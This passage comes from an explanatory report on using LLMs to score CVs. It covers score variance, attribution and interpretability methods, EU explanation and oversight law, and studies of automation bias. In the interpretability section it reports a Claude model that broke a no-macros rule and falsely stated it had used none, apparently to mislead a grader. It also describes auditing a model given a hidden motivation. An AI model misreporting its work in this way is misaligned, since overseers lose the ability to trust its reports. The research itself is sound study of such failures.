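| 9 | 2.8 | 16% | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 0.5% | 1.2 to 6.8 |

One run of each version is not enough to show whether the gap affects the score, because two runs of the same unedited CV would differ by at least 4 points about two times out of three. Even if the gap lowers the score by 4 points, the CV without the gap would score lower in about one pair out of three, and the recruiter might conclude that gaps help. The nine runs that the bank already does for each CV are also too few. With 36 runs of each version, a 4-point difference is 2.8 times its standard error, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

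Thirty-six runs of each version is also about the minimum for a reliable test of this kind. If the true effect is 4 points, a test of this size detects it about 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. A steadier model needs far fewer runs. With the typical standard deviations that Ul Haq and colleagues measured, 17 runs of each version would be enough for GPT-6 Luna and two for GPT-6.1 Sol. At the prices in their study, even 72 runs with GPT-6 Luna would cost about six cents. They would take around 12 minutes one after another, or much less if run in parallel.

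Editing the CV is harder. If the team removes the gap by extending the previous job by a year, it also adds a year of experience, which could explain a higher score. The team should therefore also test a version that keeps the gap but adds a year of experience elsewhere. A version with only a trivial change, such as a reworded hobby, would show how much the score varies when nothing important changes.

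A well-designed test shows how the career gap affects this CV's average score under the current model and prompt. It cannot show why one run gave 58 and another 67, because those differences come from sampling and rounding. To learn whether a gap affects other applicants' scores, the team would have to repeat the test on a range of CVs. That would be worth doing because career gaps often result from parental leave or illness, and a consistent penalty could amount to indirect discrimination.

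### Going through the CV line by line

The career gap was a guess, prompted by the justifications. Feature attribution instead assigns every part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output, often shown as coloured highlights. One method removes each line of the CV in turn and records how the score changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token, but they need access to the model's internal calculations.

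Removing one line at a time can miss important information that appears twice. Suppose the CV mentions a finance degree in both the opening profile and the education section. The score stays at 70 if either line is removed alone and drops to 62 if both are removed. Each mention therefore appears to contribute nothing when tested alone, although the degree is worth 8 points. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging the effect of removing a line over every possible order of removal. Removing the first mention leaves the score unchanged and removing the second lowers it by 8, so each mention is credited with 4 points. But a CV with 30 lines has more than a billion possible combinations, so the software can try only a sample.

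Because outputs vary, attributing an output to particular lines of the input is expensive as well as noisy. Removing each of 30 lines in turn produces 30 edited versions plus the original. At 36 runs per version, that is 1,116 runs, or about 87 cents for one applicant with GPT-6 Luna. A difference of 2.8 standard errors is convincing for a single planned test, but across 30 comparisons, the chance that at least one irrelevant line produces a difference that large is roughly 13%. If the team finds a suspicious line this way, it should test that line again with fresh runs.

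*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have not learned anything. It compares these results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond.

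A highlighted line is therefore weak evidence on its own, even if it looks sensible. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty and testing them against alternative hypotheses. The bank could shuffle the recorded scores among the different versions of the CV and regenerate the highlights. If the new highlights look just as convincing, the recruiter should not see either set.

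### Turning internal activity into text

Counterfactual tests and attribution by removal use only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens in between by studying activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking networks into components and describing how the components interact. According to Lindsey, who announced the team's new priorities on 3 December 2026, a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

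Translating activations into ordinary language has turned out to be more tractable. The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, the natural language autoencoder, uses two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

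$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error when always guessing the mean}}$$

A value of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lose a substantial part of the information.

The method can still reveal things that the model's output does not. In one case, a Claude model had to write a program without macros, used one anyway, and added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a presumed grader, which its output never mentioned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test with a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. An auditor using the method identified the motivation in only 12% to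 15% of attempts, but an auditor using other interpretability tools did so in less than 3%.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reflect real causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and also replaced the words that rhymed with "rabbit". They then converted the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

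The descriptions also make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Anyone can catch these errors by comparing the description with the input, but no such check exists for claims about what the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. The software also samples each description at temperature 1, so the same activation can yield a different description next time. If a recruiter used this tool to interpret a model's score, both the score and its explanation could change between runs.

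The bank could not use this method on a closed model, because it needs the model's activations. Anthropic has released the code and trained versions for several open models, so the bank's software team could experiment with the method if the bank switched to one of those. But the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long text takes too much computation. For now, the method is better suited to specialists investigating why a screener keeps marking down foreign degrees than to a recruiter with one CV. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind for monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

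Other researchers are more optimistic. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved method for reading out the concepts inside a model identified the intermediate steps of its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though the results are preliminary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. With ordinary design improvements, Cammarata finds at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what individual neurons respond to is not yet enough to explain to a recruiter why one CV scored 62.

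### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Suppose the recruiter reads the CV, agrees with the score and rejects the applicant. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* entry, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if the deployer based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejection very probably qualifies. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, and EU or national law can add other exceptions.

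Article 86 entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. It does not mention the model's inner workings. The bank would have to explain that the tool scored the CV nine times, that the average of 62 fell below the threshold of 65, and that a recruiter then reviewed and rejected the CV. It would also have to give the recruiter's reasons, which it can do reliably only if the recruiter wrote them down at the time.

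The GDPR gives a similar right. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. This covers an applicant with an average of 50 whose CV nobody opened. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person took part in the decision. According to a commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc, this overlap and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit Article 86's practical effect.

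The GDPR right already applies. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so rejected applicants can probably make little use of it before December 2027.

The Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation is required however complex the procedure is, and it must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough.

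The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The bank can produce such a counterfactual explanation even if it cannot see the model's internal calculations. But when the score varies between runs, the bank cannot honestly say that the applicant would have passed without the career gap. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the bank averages nine runs, removing the gap raises the chance of passing from 7% to 69%. The bank could say that the gap lowered the score by about 4 points on average and probably made the difference, and that scores vary between runs.

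The words "actually applied" rule out some explanations written after the decision. If the bank asks the model for a new justification when the applicant complains, the text will postdate the decision and may not reflect what determined the score. An account based on the stored scores, prompt, threshold and recruiter's notes describes the procedure the bank used. A later counterfactual test can add to that account if the bank runs it on the same model version with the same settings. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the test describes a different system. The judgment concerned a conventional credit score, so it does not settle how courts will treat LLMs. Still, an explanation that combines the original records with a properly repeated test has a good chance of meeting its standard.

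Trade secrets are the remaining obstacle. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on them, and the Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This works if the company has the information, but the bank cannot submit training details that the developer never gave it. Punzi and colleagues point out that even open models can remain opaque because their calculations are so hard to interpret.

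Even an incomplete explanation can help the applicant. According to a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The law firm Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. An applicant who learns that a year of parental leave lowered their score by four points could use that information in a discrimination claim.

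## How well overseers catch wrong outputs

A recruiter can correct a wrong score only after noticing that it is wrong. In experiments, doctors, recruiters and bank staff often miss errors in AI advice, and they also reject correct advice. Whether review helps depends on how often they make each mistake.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the task of detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs among sound ones. They use signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, in which catching a wrong output is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and changing a correct one is a false alarm.

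Suppose the bank's tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of the wrong outputs misses 20. If this overseer also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 good outputs, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 39. An overseer who catches only 30% and makes the same 19 wrong changes misses 35 and leaves 54 errors, four more than if no one had reviewed the outputs.

For $N$ outputs, the number of errors left after review is

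$$E = N\,[\,e(1-h) + (1-e)f\,]$$

where $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Review reduces errors only if $eh$ is greater than $(1-e)f$. The table shows the hit rate at which an overseer who changes 2% of good outputs breaks even.

| Outputs that are wrong | Hit rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
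| 1% | Impossible |

A more accurate tool is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If 1% of 1,000 outputs were wrong, an overseer who caught all ten errors would still introduce about 20 new ones.

This calculation counts every error equally and assumes the overseer corrects each error they catch. In recruitment, wrongly rejecting a good applicant may be much worse than an unnecessary interview. If all 50 of the tool's errors are wrongful rejections, all 19 false alarms are unnecessary interviews, and a wrongful rejection counts five times as much, even the weaker overseer reduces total harm from 250 to 194. The bank could therefore let a recruiter move applicants up freely but require a colleague's agreement before moving anyone down.

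### Ability and suspicion

Signal detection theory also separates two reasons why an overseer might miss errors. Benk (2026) explains them for AI-assisted decisions. Sensitivity is the ability to tell signal from noise, here wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before acting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The overseer who catches 60% has a $d'$ of 2.3, and the one who catches 30% has a $d'$ of 1.5.

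If the bank tells the weaker overseer to be more suspicious, the overseer's criterion changes but their sensitivity may not. This overseer can also catch 60% of the wrong outputs, but only by changing about 10% of the good ones.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Good outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| $d'$ of 2.3, catches 60% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| $d'$ of 1.5, catches 30% | 15 | 19 | 54 |
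| $d'$ of 1.5, more suspicious | 30 | 96 | 116 |
| $d'$ of 1.5, best possible criterion | 6 | 3 | 47 |

Even with the best possible criterion, the weaker overseer removes only three errors in total. To do much better, this person needs more sensitivity, which could come from knowing the job better or comparing each score with the CV.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can insert errors into an LLM's advice and see who follows them. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% chose to consult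 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average drop was about 28 points per case. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

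Other studies suggest that bad advice itself makes people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

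In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

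In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 (65%) of these cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Checking the sources, as is usually advised, did not protect physicians who misread a source as supporting the LLM.

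*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by the PcMED Project, describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, a task closer to reviewing a written justification. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of these faulty drafts. A hit rate of one third would be below the 38% that the bank's overseer needs to break even when 5% of outputs are wrong.

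### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 US adults screened CVs, with four minutes to choose three of five applicants for each job. Four applicants, two white and two non-white, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants for high-status jobs, about 90% of choices favoured white applicants, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-white applicants.

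When the AI's bias was more moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference. They also had little reason to reject any single recommendation, because the recommended applicants were qualified. This kind of discrimination shows up only across many decisions, so a recruiter who carefully reviews one CV at a time could still miss it.

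The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group worked without AI, another had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had a "fair" AI that did not.

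Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one. Without AI, their choices slightly disadvantaged men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, which also led participants to disadvantage Italians. Both AIs were random forests, a conventional technique that combines many decision trees, so the study did not test how people react to LLM text. The participants were professionals who could override the AI's recommendations.

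*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, reports that participants chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when its overall grades for the applicants differed by two points. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject automated advice "algorithm aversion", and found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. The same people can therefore reject good advice too readily and still absorb a bias from bad advice.

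### What earlier reviews found and what has changed

Researchers knew about these problems before LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that relying too much on automated advice, especially in medicine, could lead people to adopt wrong judgments. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites this meta-analysis for the view that joint performance depends on well-calibrated trust and on delegating the right tasks.

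Later trials with LLMs offer more support for AI assistance than for human oversight. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In their next trial, physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources. None of these trials showed that physicians with AI reliably outperformed the AI alone, and meta-analyses published in 2026 found varied results.

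The figures from Chanda and colleagues also suggest that the LLM improved the physicians' answers more than their review improved the LLM's. The LLM was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, while the physicians' final answers to the full set were right 82.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

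### Why LLM text is harder to check

LLMs explain their outputs fluently, which can make the outputs seem more credible. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* adds that an LLM writes in the same voice on very different subjects, so readers can't tell from its style where it is weak. This could plausibly increase automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that tested this directly.

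*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that LLM outputs can also be partly right or a matter of judgment. If a justification contains nine true statements and one false one, the true statements give a recruiter reason to trust the whole justification.

The errors are also rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes an over-reliance effect in this kind of search, in which mammogram readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when their computer aid fails. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the treatment group were wrong. But a recruiter who sees one wrong score in 20 has less reason to stay alert, and so could catch a smaller share of errors than people did in the experiments.

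An LLM's errors are less consistent than those of conventional software. If a recruiter finds that a conventional parser drops the right-hand column of a CV, they can look for the same fault in every two-column CV. An LLM may overlook the degree listed in one CV but pick up the degree listed in another with the same layout.

Running the prompt again can show an overseer which outputs to check, but not which are correct. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of a random slip on each CV, independently in each run. In a first run of 1,000 CVs, about 50 outputs are wrong. A second run corrects 47 or 48 of those but gets a similar number of other CVs wrong. The two runs therefore conflict on about 95 CVs, and the first output was correct for half of them. A recruiter who always trusts the new output would end up with about as many errors as before. Reading those 95 CVs instead would let the recruiter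 find nearly all the slips while reading less than a tenth of the total. This does not catch mistakes that the model makes in every run.

### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have the recruiter decide before seeing the tool's score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. People may dislike it, though, since users give less favourable ratings to measures that make them think harder (*Is That Clear?*, 2026).

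Recording an answer before seeing the LLM's also does not fully protect overseers from accepting its errors. The physicians in the dermatology study always did this, yet they gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they had been right and a citation seemed to support the LLM's wrong answer. The study had no group that saw the LLM's answer immediately, so it cannot show how much answering first helped. Everett and colleagues compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources.

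The bank could hide the tool's scores for CVs in the review band and the random sample of low scorers until the recruiter has recorded a decision. It would then also have independent human judgments to compare with the scores. The main drawback is the time this takes, because the recruiter has to read each CV in full.

### Explanations, evidence and signs of doubt

Explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones, according to earlier research that *Is That Clear?* summarises. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A justification that quotes the line listing a degree is easy to check, unlike a paragraph about "strong analytical potential".

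*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI assistant to people who checked whether statements were true. It compared them only on cases where the AI had low confidence, much like those in the bank's review band. Some displays helped people most when the assistant was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence and search results improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong. The bank could therefore show the relevant lines of the CV first and withhold the score and justification until later.

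General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Expressing doubt about a specific answer may work better. Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people relied less on an LLM's answers when the LLM expressed uncertainty in the first person. But this helps only if the model expresses uncertainty more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

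*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a more elaborate display with 72 AI-trained physicians. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

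The trial is good evidence that a display can improve judgment, although it cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The display may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may overlook the same foreign degree, and the light would be green despite the error.

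### Second readers

The benefit of adding a second recruiter depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors. It assumes that the recruiters judge independently, and that each catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.

| Rule | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One reader | 39 |
| Two readers, either can change the output | 46 |
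| Two readers, both must agree to change it | 32 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 19 |

If either of two readers can change an output, they catch more errors but also nearly double the false alarms. A third reader eliminates most of the missed errors and false alarms, and needs to look at only about 61 outputs.

Real readers will catch fewer errors than independent readers would, because two recruiters who see the same score and the same persuasive justification will tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, the second reader always agrees with the first, and 39 errors remain. The bank should therefore hide each reader's decision from the other and, if possible, hide the tool's output from at least one of them.

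### Planting errors

To measure how well its recruiters detect errors, the bank can mix outputs with known errors into their normal work. The software has to remove these planted cases before anyone sends a letter. Airports use a similar method when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The bank needs a larger test than the earlier example of 200 CVs with 20 wrong scores. If a recruiter caught 12 of those 20 errors, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%, which barely excludes the break-even rate of 38%. If the same recruiter wrongly changed 4 of the 180 good outputs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 6%, and at 3% the break-even hit rate rises to 57%. With 100 planted errors and the same share caught, the interval for the hit rate narrows to between 50% and 69%. The bank could collect that many errors over several months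 or pool the results of several recruiters, though the pooled figure would not show which recruiters need help.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A score of 12 for an excellent CV is much easier to notice than a 61 that should have been 70. The bank can take examples of real errors from complaints and the random sample of rejections. It should also keep planted errors fairly rare, because people who expect an error in every tenth CV may look harder than usual.

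Planted errors also give overseers feedback. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were correct, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who learns each month which errors they missed gets some of that feedback and guidance. Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing oversight designs in controlled experiments, so the bank could test two screens with the same planted errors.

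### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) calls for, seems to have a limited effect on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with faulty advice, but there was no untrained group to compare them with, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested awareness more directly by telling participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, or that relying on the fair AI would not. Participants followed the generic AI just as readily. They may have understood the warning but had other priorities, since they earned money for picking applicants who performed well. In the interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, a motive that training in automation bias does not address.

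In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them in some conditions. When the bias was severe, participants followed it about 90% of the time instead of nearly always. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes this as a sign that people can recognise bias but not cancel it out. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

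How people work may be a better guide to whether they catch wrong outputs than what they know about AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people who worked with an LLM that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and looked up specific details. The bank could learn more by recording whether a recruiter opens the CV before accepting a score than by collecting a signed statement that the recruiter has heard of automation bias.

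### The case that oversight can work

Human review can still be useful. In the dermatology study, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. People can also reject bad advice when the evidence in front of them shows that something is wrong. When the LLM's citations did not support its wrong answer, physicians resisted it 92% of the time.

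Overseers may also do better in daily practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics where some physicians received LLM-generated assessments of their patients. In an analysis, their notes were hard to distinguish from those of other physicians. This suggests that they did not simply copy the LLM, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

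Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, conclude that the evidence is mixed and point to cases where operators caught automated systems' errors. They also describe a design in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions. However, a high-risk system would need to let the overseer go outside the set, because Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to override the output.

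In their view, an overseer is effective if they meet four conditions:

- They have the power to change the system or its effects.
- They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- They have control over their own actions, including enough attention for the task.
- They intend to reduce the risk.

The experiments show how each of the last three can fail. The dermatologists could change their answers but misread the sources, the mammogram readers had to search for rare targets with an unreliable aid, and some of the HR and banking staff used their freedom to favour applicants they preferred. A better screen can help with knowledge and attention, but the bank also has to give its recruiter a reason to care about wrong rejections. For instance, it could count them in performance reviews alongside the time to fill a vacancy.

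## When human review counts as meaningful in law

A recruiter's review can fail to count in law even if the recruiter cares about wrong rejections, for example because the bank leaves too little time for it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The more common word for good human review is "meaningful", which comes mainly from data protection law and debates about human control over machines, including weapons.

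Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes them slightly. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has tangible good results, such as preventing harm. The EDPS does not offer this distinction as a legal interpretation.

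The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective oversight, whereas under the GDPR, meaningful review determines whether a decision counts as automated. A recruiter who reads every CV but misses most of the tool's errors makes human decisions without overseeing the tool effectively. If the recruiter instead checks a random sample and gets the prompt corrected, they may oversee the tool quite well, but applicants outside the sample still receive automated decisions.

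### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called this a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so it applies even if nobody objects. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

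Three exceptions allow a solely automated decision: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The bank's recruiter reads only a random sample of the CVs that average below 55. The other low scorers are rejected without anyone considering their applications, so the bank needs an exception. It could argue that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into a contract, but that is hard to defend when its staff could read a few hundred CVs. Consent is doubtful too, because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. It is safer for the bank to have a person meaningfully review each application before rejecting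 it.

The GDPR does not define meaningful human review. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes European guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under those guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement".

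### SCHUFA and the score that decides

*OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21) is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her access to her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

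The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the details. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided a valid one, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*.

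Final human approval is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. The Dutch government interprets the judgment the same way in a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, which says that a decision that depends mainly on the score is automated even if a person makes it. If a software company sold CV scores to employers who almost always followed them, the company's scoring could itself be a prohibited decision.

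The hypothetical bank scores its own applicants, so no second company is involved and the argument about a gap is weaker. But if the bank's recruiter simply adopts the score, the bank's own rejection is arguably based solely on automated processing.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, so each tool needs its own evidence. The score was a conventional estimate of whether someone would repay a loan. An LLM's score for a CV works differently, but the Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that could well include it.

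The bank can use the variation in an LLM's scores to measure directly how much recruiters rely on them. Suppose a test CV scored 63 in one run and 67 in another. The bank shows it with the 63 to some recruiters and with the 67 to others, and does the same with other CVs that scored on both sides of 65. If recruiters shortlist 85% of the CVs shown with the higher score and 15% of those shown with the lower one, the score accounts for a difference of 70 percentage points. If they judge the CVs for themselves, the difference should be close to zero. With 50 independent judgments in each group, the margin of error is at most about 20 points. The test covers only borderline CVs, but a recruiter's own judgment should matter most for those.

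### What Uber could not show

In the Uber cases, the company had human reviewers with instructions. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the first court mostly considered whether the decisions were "solely" automated, since Uber said that its Operational Risk team made them. According to LatestLaws, that court rejected the drivers' claim that meaningful human oversight was missing.

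On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of the risk team then took the final step. Their protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. But Uber did not explain how these employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the three drivers had been able to give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation.

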